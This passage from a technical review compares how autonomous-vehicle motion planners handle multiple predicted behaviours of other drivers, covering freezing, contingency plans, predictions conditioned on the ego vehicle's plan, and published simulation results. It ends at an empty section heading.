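Suppose the ego vehicle wants to join a lane where cars travel at 10 m/s, with 10 metres between them. It is 5 metres long, and its planner requires 5 metres of clearance both in front and behind, so it needs a gap of 15 metres. The predictor gives each driver a single mode, constant speed, with probability 1. Every predicted gap therefore stays 10 metres long for the whole planning horizon, and the ego vehicle waits.

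In this case, a planner with a weighted risk limit has no unlikely modes to discount, and a contingency planner has nothing to learn, so both wait, just like a planner that treats every mode as an obstacle. The predictions then come true because the other drivers have no reason to slow down for a waiting car, so checking the predictor's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

One driver could open a large enough gap by slowing slightly. If the driver brakes at 1 m/s² for two seconds and then holds 8 m/s for another second and a half, the gap ahead grows by 5 metres.

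Adding a yielding mode to the predictions solves only part of the problem. If the predictor gives yielding a 10% probability whatever the ego vehicle does, a contingency plan can include a branch that merges if a gap opens. But the planner has no reason to edge towards the lane, because doing so would not change the predicted probability, even though many drivers might yield only if the ego vehicle edged forward.

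### Two causes of freezing

A planner can therefore freeze because it uses its predictions too strictly or because the predictions leave out how others react. Fixing one problem does not fix the other. In *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control*, Oliveira, Nair and Wahlberg (2023) simulated situations that help distinguish these two causes.

In one example, a self-driving car approaches a traffic light but cannot yet see its colour. The light does not react to the car, so the result depends only on how the planner handles the two possible colours. A planner that assumes red until it can see the light prepares to stop every time. A branching planner that gives red and green equal weight slows down less and can still stop comfortably. In the simulations, it had a lower average cost than the first planner and was equally safe. A third planner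 optimised its driving for green but kept an emergency stop available. It did well when red was rare, but otherwise its abrupt braking made it worse than the branching planner.

In another simulation, the ego vehicle merges near a human driver who may speed up, keep the same speed or slow down, and who adjusts to any car in front. A planner that needed one trajectory for all three cases stayed behind the other car, even though the model included the driver's reactions. The branching planner prepared to go in front if the driver slowed down and to stay behind otherwise.

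The third simulation changes only the predictions. The ego vehicle is stopped and is about to join a road where another car is approaching fast. If the planner assumes that the approaching driver will keep the same speed, the ego vehicle waits. Oliveira and colleagues warn that in packed traffic it could wait indefinitely. If the planner predicts that the driver will slow down for a car ahead, the ego vehicle goes first. The researchers limit how hard the other driver may have to brake, so that the ego vehicle does not force its way in.

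They also point out that Chen and colleagues' branching planner, which edged forward before overtaking, can still freeze because, within each behaviour it predicts, the other car follows the same path whatever the self-driving car does.

### Predictions that depend on the ego vehicle's plan

An ordinary predictor estimates $p(s \mid x)$ from observations alone, while a conditional predictor estimates $p(s \mid x, \tau)$, which also depends on a possible ego trajectory $\tau$. The planner can then estimate what other drivers are likely to do if the ego vehicle waits and if it goes.

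Oliveira and colleagues use a simple rule for this. If the human driver is below their desired speed and has the ego vehicle in front, their acceleration is

$$u^H = K_v (v^A - v^H) + K_d (d - d_{\text{ref}})$$

where $v^A$ and $v^H$ are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the human-driven car, $d$ is the distance between them, $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the distance the driver wants to keep, and $K_v$ and $K_d$ set how strongly the driver responds. If the ego vehicle moves in close ahead at a lower speed, both terms become negative and the predicted driver brakes.

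Oliveira and colleagues also let the ego vehicle influence whether another driver yields. At an intersection without priority rules, they estimate the chance that the other driver crosses first from how safely that driver could still cross or stop. They base this estimate on a simulator study of thirty experienced drivers. When the planner used fixed 50:50 odds, the ego vehicle slowed down to prepare for both outcomes. With the driver model, it sped up to show that it meant to cross, which raised the predicted probability of the other driver stopping to 86%. It also planned to brake more abruptly if the other driver did not stop. These results show what the planner does if the model is right, but the researchers did not test whether real drivers would yield to it.

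Predictors can also learn reactions from recorded traffic. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) trains a model to do this by giving it the future trajectories of some vehicles as an extra input. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) includes a scene where the model predicts that another car will pass first if the ego vehicle plans to stop, and will yield if the ego vehicle plans to go. In some scenes, however, the model predicted that other vehicles would not react and would collide with the ego vehicle. *INTERACT* (2026) reports that most existing predictors still ignore the ego vehicle's plan.

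Conditional predictions create a circular problem because the planner needs a prediction to choose a plan, but the prediction depends on the plan. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) solves this by trying out many plans. The planner generates random variations of its previous plan and groups similar ones. A learned traffic model called SMART then simulates several possible responses to one plan from each group.

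The model works in short steps, and each driver's next movement depends on where everyone, including the ego vehicle, has been so far, so a simulated driver cannot react to a manoeuvre the ego vehicle has not yet begun. The planner estimates the cost and collision risk of each plan, then averages the plans, giving much more weight to those with lower costs. Edging forward can lower a plan's estimated risk if it makes clear whether the other driver will yield, so the planner may edge forward without a separate instruction to gather information.

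They compared five versions of the planner in nuPlan, with simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. All versions used the same traffic model and optimisation method.

| Predicted responses of other drivers | Lane merges completed | On-ramp collisions | Left-turn deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the ego plan | 37.5% | 10% | 15% |
| Based only on the previous ego plan | 56.25% | 25% | 10% |
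| Most likely response to each candidate plan | 62.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Several responses per plan, with fixed probabilities | 56.25% | 15% | 30% |
| Several responses per plan, with probabilities updated over the horizon | 75% | 0% | 5% |

The version in the first row weighs several predictions by probability instead of treating each one as an obstacle, but it still completed only half as many lane merges as the version in the last row. This suggests that using probabilities does not make up for ignoring how other drivers react.

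The benefit was less consistent in the left turns, where two of the conditional versions got stuck more often than the one that ignored the ego plan. The samples are also small. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues report 20 runs per scenario, although the merge percentages correspond to 16 runs. With no collisions in 20 runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as 14%.

### When the other driver does not yield

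In the on-ramp simulations, the three simpler conditional versions collided in 15% to 25% of runs, compared with 10% for the version that ignored the ego plan, because they assigned too high a probability to the approaching driver making room. Trautman and Krause had warned of this danger in 2010. A planner that predicts everyone will give way to whatever path the robot chooses in effect assumes that the robot controls the crowd. They argued that such a robot would be obnoxious and potentially dangerous, so they modelled mutual avoidance instead.

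A predictor can learn this overconfidence from recorded traffic. Suppose half of all drivers are willing to yield and the other half never do. People can often tell which is which, so they merge in front of 90% of the willing drivers and only 10% of the others. So in 90% of the recorded merges, the other driver yielded. Without the cues those people used, a predictor will learn that merging leads the other driver to yield 90% of the time. But if the ego vehicle merges without using those cues, only half of the drivers will yield.

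*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that adding a planned action to a predictor's input does not show how others would respond to that action without further assumptions about cause and effect.

Even a driver who is willing to yield needs time to react. If the ego vehicle pulls out 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s and holds a steady 5 m/s, the gap closes at 5 m/s. A driver who reacts after one second has 3 metres left and must brake at about 4.2 m/s² to avoid a collision. A driver who looks away for 1.6 seconds hits the ego vehicle. In the dining hall, a similar misjudgement would usually have caused a bump at walking pace or less.

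Simulations can hide this risk if their drivers or pedestrians are too accommodating. One of the planners that Trautman and Patel tested had no collisions in a crowd simulator. But when it replaced one person at a time in recordings of real pedestrians, it came dangerously close to others in 17% of runs. This second test probably overstates the danger, because the recorded pedestrians could not react.

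A contingency planner can use conditional predictions to choose its approach without relying on them for safety, because the stretch its plans share has to be safe even if the driver does not yield. In the merging example, the ego vehicle would edge towards the lane, watch for a gap, and enter only once the gap reaches 15 metres.

*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) simulates a merge in which the self-driving car changes its plan in this way. The driver behind the gap responds after half a second by speeding up to close it, so the car merges in front of a more patient driver farther back. When all the drivers are aggressive, the car keeps slowing down until it can merge. Planning for reactions therefore cannot remove every delay, because some drivers refuse to make room, and a car that keeps waiting for them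 may block the road.

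## Simulations that compare ways of planning around several predictions

Researchers can compare ways of planning by running several planners through the same simulated traffic. In most of these comparisons, a planner that has to avoid every predicted trajectory with a single plan drives more slowly than the others or finds no way forward, but in one from October 2026, such a planner did best. The results differ partly because the researchers simulated different traffic and measured different things.

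### Overtaking and turning under one risk limit

Mustafa and colleagues tested their contingency planner in CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated driving scenes. They compared it with a planner that looked for a single trajectory suited to every mode and with one that considered only the most likely mode. All three planners used the same generator to produce candidate trajectories and the same cost function to rank them, and all three had to keep collision risk, weighted by severity, below 5%.

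The comparison also included branch MPC, by Chen and colleagues, and a version of the contingency planner that took mode probabilities directly from the predictor, whereas the full version updates them as the other car moves.

In the first test, the ego vehicle had to overtake a car that might keep its speed, slow down or change lane. The other car started from 30 different positions. Its simulated driver was less likely to choose a manoeuvre that conflicted with the ego vehicle's plan. The planners looked 3.2 seconds ahead, and the contingency plans branched after 1.2 seconds.

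| Planner | Time to overtake | Average speed | Minimum distance | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan for all modes | Never completed | 14.9 m/s | 1.20 m | 0% |
| Most likely mode only | 3.71 s | 17.6 m/s | 0.48 m | 2.74% |
| Branch MPC | 4.68 s | 15.3 m/s | 0.82 m | 0% |
| Contingency, predictor's probabilities | 4.46 s | 16.7 m/s | 0.84 m | 0% |
| Contingency, updated probabilities | 3.84 s | 17.1 m/s | 0.61 m | 0% |

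The planner limited to a single plan never found a safe way to change lanes while the other car might still do any of three things. Ignoring the less likely possibilities gained only 0.13 seconds over the full contingency planner, and it led to collisions.

The other two tests took place at junctions and used a five-second horizon and a branching time of 2.4 seconds. At a T-junction without traffic rules, two other cars each had two options, and all four combinations were initially equally likely. Mustafa and colleagues set the other cars' initial speeds so that they would reach the junction first and the ego vehicle would have to respond. In the last test, the ego vehicle turned left at an intersection where other cars might yield or take priority. The researchers ran each planner 100 times at each junction.

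| Planner | T-junction: distance covered | Average speed | Minimum distance | Collision rate | Left turn: distance covered | Average speed | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan for all modes | 83.2 m | 6.1 m/s | 2.08 m | 0% | 29.2 m | 5.9 m/s | 0% |
| Most likely mode only | 96.6 m | 7.4 m/s | 1.06 m | 3.94% | 42.3 m | 8.5 m/s | 3.47% |
| Contingency, predictor's probabilities | 85.6 m | 6.6 m/s | 1.94 m | 0% | 37.7 m | 7.5 m/s | 0% |
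| Contingency, updated probabilities | 91.3 m | 7.0 m/s | 1.58 m | 0% | 40.7 m | 8.1 m/s | 0% |

With the single plan, the ego vehicle covered 9% less distance than with the full contingency planner at the T-junction and 28% less in the left turn. The left-turn figures cover only five seconds of driving, calculated by dividing distance by speed. After those five seconds, the ego vehicle was 11.5 metres further back with the single plan, or about 1.4 seconds behind at the contingency planner's speed. The final delay could be longer because it was still waiting for others to cross.

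Braking later had drawbacks at the T-junction. The contingency planner's peak acceleration or braking averaged 2.9 m/s², compared with 1.2 m/s² for the single plan, and the contingency planner came half a metre closer to other cars.

The collision rates cannot be shares of runs. One collision in 30 runs would be 3.3%, which is already more than the reported 2.74%, and 3.94% of 100 runs is not a whole number. The rates are probably shares of something else, such as time steps, so they show which planner was less safe but not how often a manoeuvre would end in a crash.

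### How much of the gain comes from updated probabilities

In these tests, Mustafa and colleagues also used the updated probabilities to weight the single plan's collision risk, so a predicted trajectory gradually lost influence once the other driver was visibly doing something else. A planner that treated every predicted trajectory as an obstacle, regardless of its probability, would have had fewer trajectories to choose from and would probably have done worse.

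The contingency planner's advantage comes partly from branching and partly from updating its probabilities. At the T-junction, branching alone took the car 2.4 metres further than the single plan, and updating added another 5.7 metres. In the left turn, branching added 8.5 metres and updating added 3.0. Updating also explains most of the planner's lead over Chen and colleagues' branch MPC in the overtaking test, since without it the planner was only 0.22 seconds faster.

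Mustafa and colleagues then repeated the T-junction test with branching times from 0.2 to 5 seconds. With a branching time of 5 seconds, the whole planning horizon, the contingency planner did no better than the single plan, as expected from theory. Earlier branching made the car faster but raised the highest risk it took. At 2.0 seconds or less, the planner sometimes could not stay within the 5% limit and fell back on the least risky trajectory.

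The exact branching time mattered little as long as it was near the middle of the horizon. The car covered 91.3 metres with the fixed value of 2.4 seconds and 91.7 metres with a value worked out in hindsight from the moment the other drivers' intentions had become clear. It covered 89.9 and 88.8 metres with two formulas that recalculated the branching time at every step.

### Responding to the other car, or using its probabilities

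A planner can lose time by ignoring probabilities and by ignoring information it will soon receive. *Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving with Uncertain, Multi-modal Predictions* (Nair, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measured these two effects separately by testing three versions of one planner. The first plans a single fixed sequence of inputs and applies the same risk limit to every predicted mode. The second plans responses to the other car's mode and to its deviations from the predicted path. The third also divides the risk budget among modes according to their probabilities.

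The simulations covered a left turn across an oncoming car and a lane change between two other vehicles, using predictions from MultiPath. The planners planned two seconds ahead with a risk limit of 2%, and each version ran from 50 starting conditions per scene. The times in the table are relative to a reference drive that ignores other traffic.

| Version | Left turn: steps with a valid plan | Relative time | Lane change: steps with a valid plan | Relative time |
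|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, equal risk limits | 81.1% | 1.53 | 82.6% | 1.32 |
| Responsive plan, equal risk limits | 98.4% | 1.10 | 96.1% | 1.07 |
| Responsive plan, risk divided by probability | 99.9% | 1.09 | 98.8% | 1.06 |

Letting the plan respond produced nearly all the improvement. Using the probabilities helped the planner find a valid plan slightly more often but saved almost no time. Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour also found a small gain from dividing the risk budget.

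The responsive plans took longer to compute. In the lane change, the third version needed 397 milliseconds per step on average, compared with 36 for the fixed plan. The simulator paused while the planners ran, so the extra time did not affect the driving.

A simpler simulation shows that stopping is not always safe. The ego vehicle approaches a yellow traffic light at 13.9 m/s, with another car less than 13 metres behind it. If the light turns red, the ego vehicle has to stop. If the light stays yellow, the car behind may keep its speed, and the ego vehicle has to stay at least 7 metres ahead of it. The planner with a fixed plan never found a solution, and the two cars collided. The third version drove through when the light stayed yellow and stopped when it turned red.

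Nair and colleagues also tested a lane change with a real car on a test site, where a computer simulated the surrounding vehicles. With the fixed plan, the car could no longer find a valid plan, and a backup controller kept it in its lane and slowed it down. With the third version, the car completed the lane change. The simulated vehicles never changed lane, although the predictions allowed for it, so the fixed plan's caution was unnecessary in this test.

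### A setting between one mode and all of them

A planner does not have to choose between the most likely mode and all modes. Zhou, Olofsson and Frisk (2022), in *Interaction-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Modal Obstacle Uncertainty Predictions*, describe a motorway planner with an adjustable setting, $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1. If the modes lie far enough apart, a mode counts as an obstacle when

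$$\pi_k \ge \varepsilon \cdot \max_j \pi_j$$

Suppose another car has probability 0.3 of changing to the left lane, 0.5 of staying in its lane, and 0.2 of changing to the right lane. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the planner avoids all three modes. With $\varepsilon = 0.8$, it avoids only the most likely one. A low $\varepsilon$ can be even more restrictive than treating each mode as a separate obstacle, because the planner draws one rectangle around all the modes it has to avoid and so also avoids the road between them.

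In 300 simulated cases where another car cut in front of the ego vehicle, Zhou and colleagues compared their planner with one that used a single prediction. Their planner increased the average minimum distance between the two cars by 2.21 metres with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and by 0.43 metres with $\varepsilon = 0.4$. They did not report how much time the ego vehicle lost as a result. In a scene from recorded motorway traffic, their planner left more room to the car ahead than the human driver had, especially at low settings of $\varepsilon$.

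This planner can always find a solution because it treats the safety distance as a strong preference, not a hard constraint. More caution therefore leads to earlier braking and larger gaps. In a separate numerical comparison, Zhou and colleagues found that planning a separate response to each mode was less conservative, particularly when one mode was very unlikely. They used a single trajectory because planning separate responses took much longer to compute.

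### A single plan that outperformed its rivals

In October 2026, Manas and Paschke reported the strongest result in favour of a single plan that avoids every predicted mode. They tested their planner 50 times in each of six scenarios, which had 1 to 12 other vehicles. Each run lasted at most eight seconds and counted as a success if the self-driving car came within 5 metres of its goal and reached at least half its target speed, without a collision, a rule violation or a planning failure that ended the run.

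They compared it with a planner that used only the most likely mode and with two forms of branch MPC. The first, from *An Efficient Risk-aware Branch MPC for Automated Driving* (Zhang, Pantazis and colleagues, 2024), was designed to cope with inaccurate mode probabilities. The second, from *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023), was designed for merging and validated on real traffic data. The table gives the success rates.

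| Scenario | Single plan for all modes | Most likely mode only | Risk-aware branch MPC | Game-theoretic branch MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Difficult left turn | 100% | 96% | 80% | 90% |
| Highway merge | 100% | 40% | 30% | 98% |
| Multimodal intersection | 100% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| No-passing zone | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Busy highway | 100% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
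| All runs | 99.3% | 39.3% | 45.0% | 49.0% |

The single plan had no collisions in 300 runs. The most-likely-mode planner collided in 15.3% of runs and the risk-aware branch MPC in 2.7%, while the game-theoretic one had no collisions.

The two branch planners abandoned 44.3% and 49.7% of their runs, mainly because the solver exceeded its limit of 600 milliseconds, so most of their failures do not reflect how cautiously they drove. A single overrun ended a branch planner's run, whereas Manas and Paschke's planner could use its fallbacks and continue. A version of their planner without any fallback also completed every run, which suggests that its optimisation problem was easier to solve.

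Computing time affected even their own planner. Without the step that drops out-of-reach constraints, its success rate fell from 99.3% to 97.0%. The step's only effect is to cut average planning time from 153 to 111 milliseconds, so the seven additional failures probably came from slower computation.

The comparison with the most-likely-mode planner is also confounded. That planner used only the most likely mode, but it also lacked the main planner's hard distance constraints and clearance costs, so either difference could have caused its collisions. A fairer baseline would have applied the same hard constraints to the most likely mode alone.

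### What the multimodal intersection shows

The overall success rate is also a limited measure of performance with multiple predictions, because Manas and Paschke describe only one of the six scenarios, the multimodal intersection, as giving the planner alternative trajectories for the other vehicles. That scenario is therefore the most relevant to the rule.

At this intersection, the single plan succeeded in all 50 runs and the risk-aware branch MPC in 47. If both planners were equally reliable, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in four. The game-theoretic branch MPC abandoned every run here, although it succeeded in 98% of the highway merges, the task it was designed for. Its score of 0% is therefore not evidence of whether branching makes a car more or less cautious.

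The result shows that a planner can avoid every predicted mode without freezing, at least at this intersection. It does not show that branching is worse, because a branching planner did about as well as the single plan when it could compute its plans in time.

Several features of the test made freezing less likely, including the planner's three-second horizon, which let it ignore later conflicts. But a short horizon cannot be the whole explanation, because Mustafa and colleagues' single plan never overtook with a horizon of 3.2 seconds, and Nair and colleagues' fixed plan often had no solution with a horizon of two seconds.

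The size of the obstacles probably matters more. Nair and colleagues enlarged each obstacle as the prediction became less certain, whereas Manas and Paschke kept the safety distance at 4.3 metres however far ahead they predicted. Manas and Paschke also treated the ego vehicle as a point, which leaves it more room than a real car would have. Two 5-metre cars in line with their centres 4.3 metres apart would overlap by 0.7 metres. Manas and Paschke note that their collision counts are therefore lower bounds.

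Their model did not limit sideways acceleration either, so the ego vehicle could swerve more sharply than passengers might accept. They report that adding this limit lowers the success rate in tight turns.

The planner also departs from the strict rule by postponing some decisions. It tries to postpone when a car is within 9 metres and that car's two most likely modes differ by less than 0.25 in probability, when traffic is dense, or when a crossing car is very close. It searches a fixed list of simple commands for one that stays clear of every mode for up to 1.5 seconds. If it finds one, it applies that command for a tenth of a second and then reconsiders. Otherwise it computes a full plan.

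While the other driver's intention is unclear, the ego vehicle needs a safe trajectory for only half the usual horizon. By the next cycle it has new measurements, much as it would at the end of the shared part of a contingency plan. The planner postponed its decision in 10.5% of all time steps, and in 16.5% to 22.0% of steps in the three intersection scenarios. Manas and Paschke did not test the same planner without postponement, so it is unknown how much postponement contributed to the results.

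Travel time did not affect success in these runs as long as the ego vehicle arrived within eight seconds, so a planner that waited two seconds before crossing could score as well as one that never slowed down. By a similar pass-or-fail standard, Mustafa and colleagues' single plan might have passed at the T-junction, where it covered 9% less distance but had no collisions. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline figures suggest.

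### Acting on the most likely intention

In another study from October 2026, *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, Xu, Park and colleagues reported good results for a planner that acts on only one of another car's possible intentions. Their pipeline estimates how likely the car is to go straight, turn left or turn right, then calculates the probability of a collision if the car does the most likely of the three.

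If this probability is at most 1%, the ego vehicle may use its whole lane. If it is higher, the planner keeps the ego vehicle in the part of its lane before any ground the other car would drive over. The ego vehicle is already in the permitted part, so the planner always has a solution.

They simulated 100 encounters with one other car at an intersection without traffic lights and compared their planner with two others. The first assumed that the other car would keep its current speed and direction. The second used the same intention estimates and forecasts as theirs, but at each time step it required a safety margin that grew with the uncertainty. The times below are for successful runs, relative to the time needed without other traffic.

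| Planner | Collisions | Reached the goal | Neither | Planning cycles without a solution | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely intention | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.91 |
| Constant speed and direction | 36% | 64% | 0% | 0% | 1.23 |
| Chance constraints | 10% | 58% | 32% | 14.2% | 1.91 |

The planner that assumed a constant direction collided in 35 of the 37 runs in which the other car turned left. The chance-constrained planner often failed because the margin it required became wider than the lane. In 25 of the same 37 runs, it neither collided nor reached its goal.

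Xu and colleagues attribute the collisions to the ego vehicle repeating its last valid command when this planner found no solution. Braking instead might have avoided some of them. Xu and colleagues do not specify whether the planner had to satisfy the margin for every intention or only for the most likely one, so its failures are clearer evidence against margins that keep growing than against planning for several intentions.

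Xu and colleagues used the most likely intention instead of a probability-weighted sum because the sum can understate the danger of an unlikely but hazardous intention. But their planner leaves that intention out of the collision check. As a safeguard, the planner becomes more cautious when two intentions are about equally likely, because the other car's estimated position is then less certain. This gives little protection when the dangerous intention has a low probability.

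They also tested how much the planner depends on its estimate of the other car's intention by replacing the estimate with a randomly chosen intention, which was wrong two-thirds of the time. Collisions rose from 0% to 29%. In the main simulation, the other car always followed one of the three intentions, so the software had a good chance of recognising which one.

The planner also ran on small wheeled robots in a 3-by-3-metre test area. In one run, the other robot zigzagged in a way that matched none of the three intentions. The estimated probabilities kept swinging, and the ego robot held back until the other robot's direction became clear. It crossed safely in 15.3 seconds, compared with 7.5 to 13.2 seconds in the other three runs.

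Even when it planned for one intention, the ego vehicle in the simulation took nearly twice as long as it would have without traffic, and it still took 1.47 times as long when the other car turned right. One reason is that the planner blocks the other car's entire path without considering when that car will be there, so the ego vehicle cannot use a gap before the other car arrives.

### Simulated drivers and rival planners

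The choice of simulated drivers can determine which planner appears best. A cautious planner avoids collisions that a less cautious one would have when many drivers turn across the ego vehicle's path, but it only loses time when none do. In Nair and colleagues' simulations, the other vehicles always drove straight ahead, so preparing for any other manoeuvre could never help.

At Mustafa and colleagues' T-junction, by contrast, each car's two options started out equally likely. Xu and colleagues drew each intention at random from three possibilities. These tests show what happens when a driver's intention is unclear, but they show little about how a planner reacts to a mode with a probability of 1% or 2%. To test whether such modes cause needless braking, a simulation would need drivers who carry them out about 1% or 2% of the time.

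In Mustafa and colleagues' tests, each car had only two or three modes, fewer than many learned predictors return. In real traffic, a car following a single plan may therefore have to wait more often than in these tests, and contingency plans may take longer to compute.

The simulations have too few runs to show that a planner is safe. If a planner has no collisions in 100 runs, its true collision rate could still be about 3%, which is roughly a thousand times the limit of 1 in 36,500 calculated earlier.

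Researchers also usually build and tune the rival planners themselves, and in each of these studies their own planner performed better. Chen and colleagues' branch MPC overtook another car in their own simulation, but in Mustafa and colleagues' simulation it was slower than the planner Mustafa and colleagues had designed. They had adjusted the branch MPC's cost function to match their own planner's as closely as possible. Manas and Paschke gave every planner the same time limit, but this favoured the one they had optimised for speed. It is more informative to compare versions of one planner, as Nair and colleagues did with three versions of theirs and Mustafa and colleagues did by testing theirs with and without updated probabilities.

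### Different meanings of "conservative"

Researchers measure excessive caution in ways that can contradict one another. Zhou and colleagues treat a larger minimum distance as a gain in safety, while Nair and colleagues treat it as a sign of a more conservative planner. In Nair and colleagues' simulated left turn, the fixed plan took the longest and kept the largest distance, 3.88 metres compared with 3.07 for the best version.

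Other measures are how far the car drives, how often the planner has no solution, and whether the car reaches its goal. A planner can do well on one measure and badly on another. Xu and colleagues' planner always had a solution but was slow, with an average travel time 1.91 times that of a drive without traffic. The fixed plan that Nair and colleagues tested in the left turn had no solution in almost a fifth of its steps, yet its relative time was lower, at 1.53. The scenes were different, so these figures cannot be used to compare how cautious the two planners were.

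## Tests on recorded traffic with learned predictors

In a simulation with invented drivers, the researcher decides what the other cars may do. Recorded traffic shows what real drivers did, and a learned predictor gives the planner the kind of forecasts it would receive on the road. Both make a test more realistic, but a recording cannot show how other drivers would have responded if the ego vehicle had driven differently.

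### Replayed and reactive traffic

The simplest test on recorded traffic is an open-loop test, which compares a forecast or plan with what happened next. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out that such a test scores one prediction against one recorded future, so it cannot detect errors that build up as the car keeps replanning. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car through the recorded scene and replans at every step.

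The simulator then has to move the other vehicles. In replay, they follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. With reactive traffic, a driver model controls them. The nuPlan benchmark, built on more than 1,300 hours of recorded driving, offers both. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) uses replay so that every predictor it compares faces the same traffic.

Replay can make caution look worse or better than it is. Suppose a human driver crossed a junction and another car passed just behind. If the planner slows the ego vehicle, the replayed car hits it, although a real driver would have braked. In a merge, replayed drivers never make room, so waiting may look wiser than it is. Replay also hides standoffs, where two cars wait for each other, because the replayed car sets off at the recorded moment.

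Some studies instead check a finished plan against new samples from the same predictor that supplied the forecasts. This measures how well the planner handles its forecasts, but not whether the forecasts are accurate.

A closed-loop test also needs a second planner for comparison. In *CogDrive*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a contingency planner through intersections with replayed traffic, but reported no driving results for another planner. They left out traditional search-based planners on the grounds that these often freeze in dense traffic, but did not measure this. Their test therefore does not isolate the effect of using several modes.

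### LookOut and its rivals

In *LookOut*, Cui, Casas and colleagues (2021) made a more useful comparison by giving different planners the same predictions. Their system predicts whole-scene futures, each with one trajectory for every road user. In one future, an oncoming car might turn while a pedestrian waits. They trained the predictor to favour futures that require different responses from the ego vehicle over futures that merely look different.

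A separate network scores each future, and the system converts the scores into probabilities. Since a recording shows only one outcome, they trained this network towards the target

$$q(Y_k) = \frac{e^{-\alpha \lVert Y_k - Y^* \rVert}}{\sum_j e^{-\alpha \lVert Y_j - Y^* \rVert}}$$

where $Y_k$ is a predicted future, $Y^*$ is the recorded one, and $\alpha = 10$. Futures close to the recording share the credit, whereas winner-take-all training gives it all to the closest.

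The planner then chooses a shared first stretch of one second:

$$\min_{\tau_{0:t_b}} \Big[ \max_k c(\tau_{0:t_b}, Y_k) + \sum_k p(Y_k)\, g(x_{t_b}, Y_k) \Big]$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the shared stretch, and $g$ is the lowest cost of continuing from its end point $x_{t_b}$ if future $Y_k$ occurs. The first term takes the worst case over all futures, regardless of probability, while the second weights each continuation by its probability.

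The tests recreated difficult scenes from driving logs and ran for about 18 seconds each. Other road users followed the recording until the ego vehicle's actions made the scene diverge from it, and then they started reacting. The simulator generated lidar measurements, so the system had to detect the other road users itself. The three versions below predicted futures with the same method.

| Version | Runs with a collision | Distance covered | Average jerk |
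|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency plan, estimated probabilities | 7.93% | 62.65 m | 4.69 m/s³ |
| Contingency plan, equal probabilities | 9.15% | 60.24 m | 4.96 m/s³ |
| Single plan, estimated probabilities | 12.80% | 55.87 m | 6.26 m/s³ |

Replacing the contingency plan with a single plan reduced the distance by 6.8 metres, or 11%, while ignoring the probabilities reduced it by 2.4 metres. Nair and colleagues also found in their simulations that the contingency plan mattered more than the probabilities. The collision rates correspond to 13, 15 and 21 collisions in 164 runs, so chance could explain the differences in safety.

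The single plan minimised the average cost over all futures, so it was less strict than a plan that must avoid every one. Cui, Casas and colleagues note that a planner minimising the worst-case cost would brake hard even for a very unlikely crossing, but they did not test one. Averaging may explain some of the single plan's extra collisions, because it allows a plan that is dangerous in an unlikely future, even during the first second.

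They also paired the single-plan method with several older predictors. With one called CVAE, the car covered 55.93 metres and collided in 8.54% of runs. With CVAE-DPP, which adds a method for making predictions more diverse, it covered only 21.17 metres and collided in 17.07%. More diverse predictions can therefore make a car both slower and less safe when it has to use a single plan for all of them.

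Without the reward for predicting futures that required different ego plans, LookOut covered 68.79 metres, about 6 metres more than the full system. But collisions rose from 7.93% to 10.98%, and average jerk nearly doubled. Preparing for relevant dangers therefore slowed the car somewhat, even with a contingency planner, but probably made it safer.

### Grouping sampled futures by mode

Some predictors produce random samples of the future instead of a short list of trajectories. A planner can draw many samples and look for one plan that avoids them all, which engineers call the scenario approach. With enough samples, the plan is very likely to stay within a chosen risk limit. Ahn, Chen and colleagues (2021) show in *Safe Motion Planning against Multimodal Distributions based on a Scenario Approach* why this method can be far too cautious when the samples fall into distinct groups.

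In the standard version, the planner must at each moment pass another vehicle on a single side that works for every sample. Suppose an obstacle on a line may lie anywhere from $-c$ to $-1$ or from $1$ to $c$. The point 0 is safe, but the planner cannot choose it because it is to the right of one interval and to the left of the other. The planner has to go beyond $c$ instead, however large $c$ is.

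Ahn and colleagues instead sort the samples by mode and draw a separate region around each group. The planner can then pass each region on a different side. In a simulated lane change with a risk limit of 5%, a truck might brake or accelerate.

| | All samples together | Samples grouped by mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, where lower is better | −2.08 | −6.79 |
| Fresh samples that broke the safety constraint | 0.25% | 3.34% |
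| Computing time | 4.20 s | 0.18 s |

The first planner slowed down to change lanes, while the second fitted the ego vehicle between the positions the truck would reach by braking and by accelerating. The cost combines progress with reaching the new lane, so it does not directly measure time saved. The less cautious plan used more of the permitted risk but stayed within the limit.

The second planner still needed a single plan that avoided both groups. Treating each mode as a separate obstacle, rather than merging all the samples into one, therefore made the car less cautious. Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour later found the same benefit.

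Ahn and colleagues then used predictions from Trajectron++ for a recorded intersection in nuScenes. The ego vehicle was approaching while two other cars were about to turn. After the researchers merged modes with a probability below 10% into the rest, one of these cars had three predicted modes and the other had one.

With all samples together, no valid plan existed. Grouping them produced a four-second plan in 0.14 seconds, but the ego vehicle still could not cross because the first car's predicted modes left no gap. The plan had no conflict with any of 100,000 fresh samples, although the risk limit was 10%. Ahn and colleagues add that predictions from leading models often vary too much for the ego vehicle to make progress.

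### When an unlikely manoeuvre displaces a likely one

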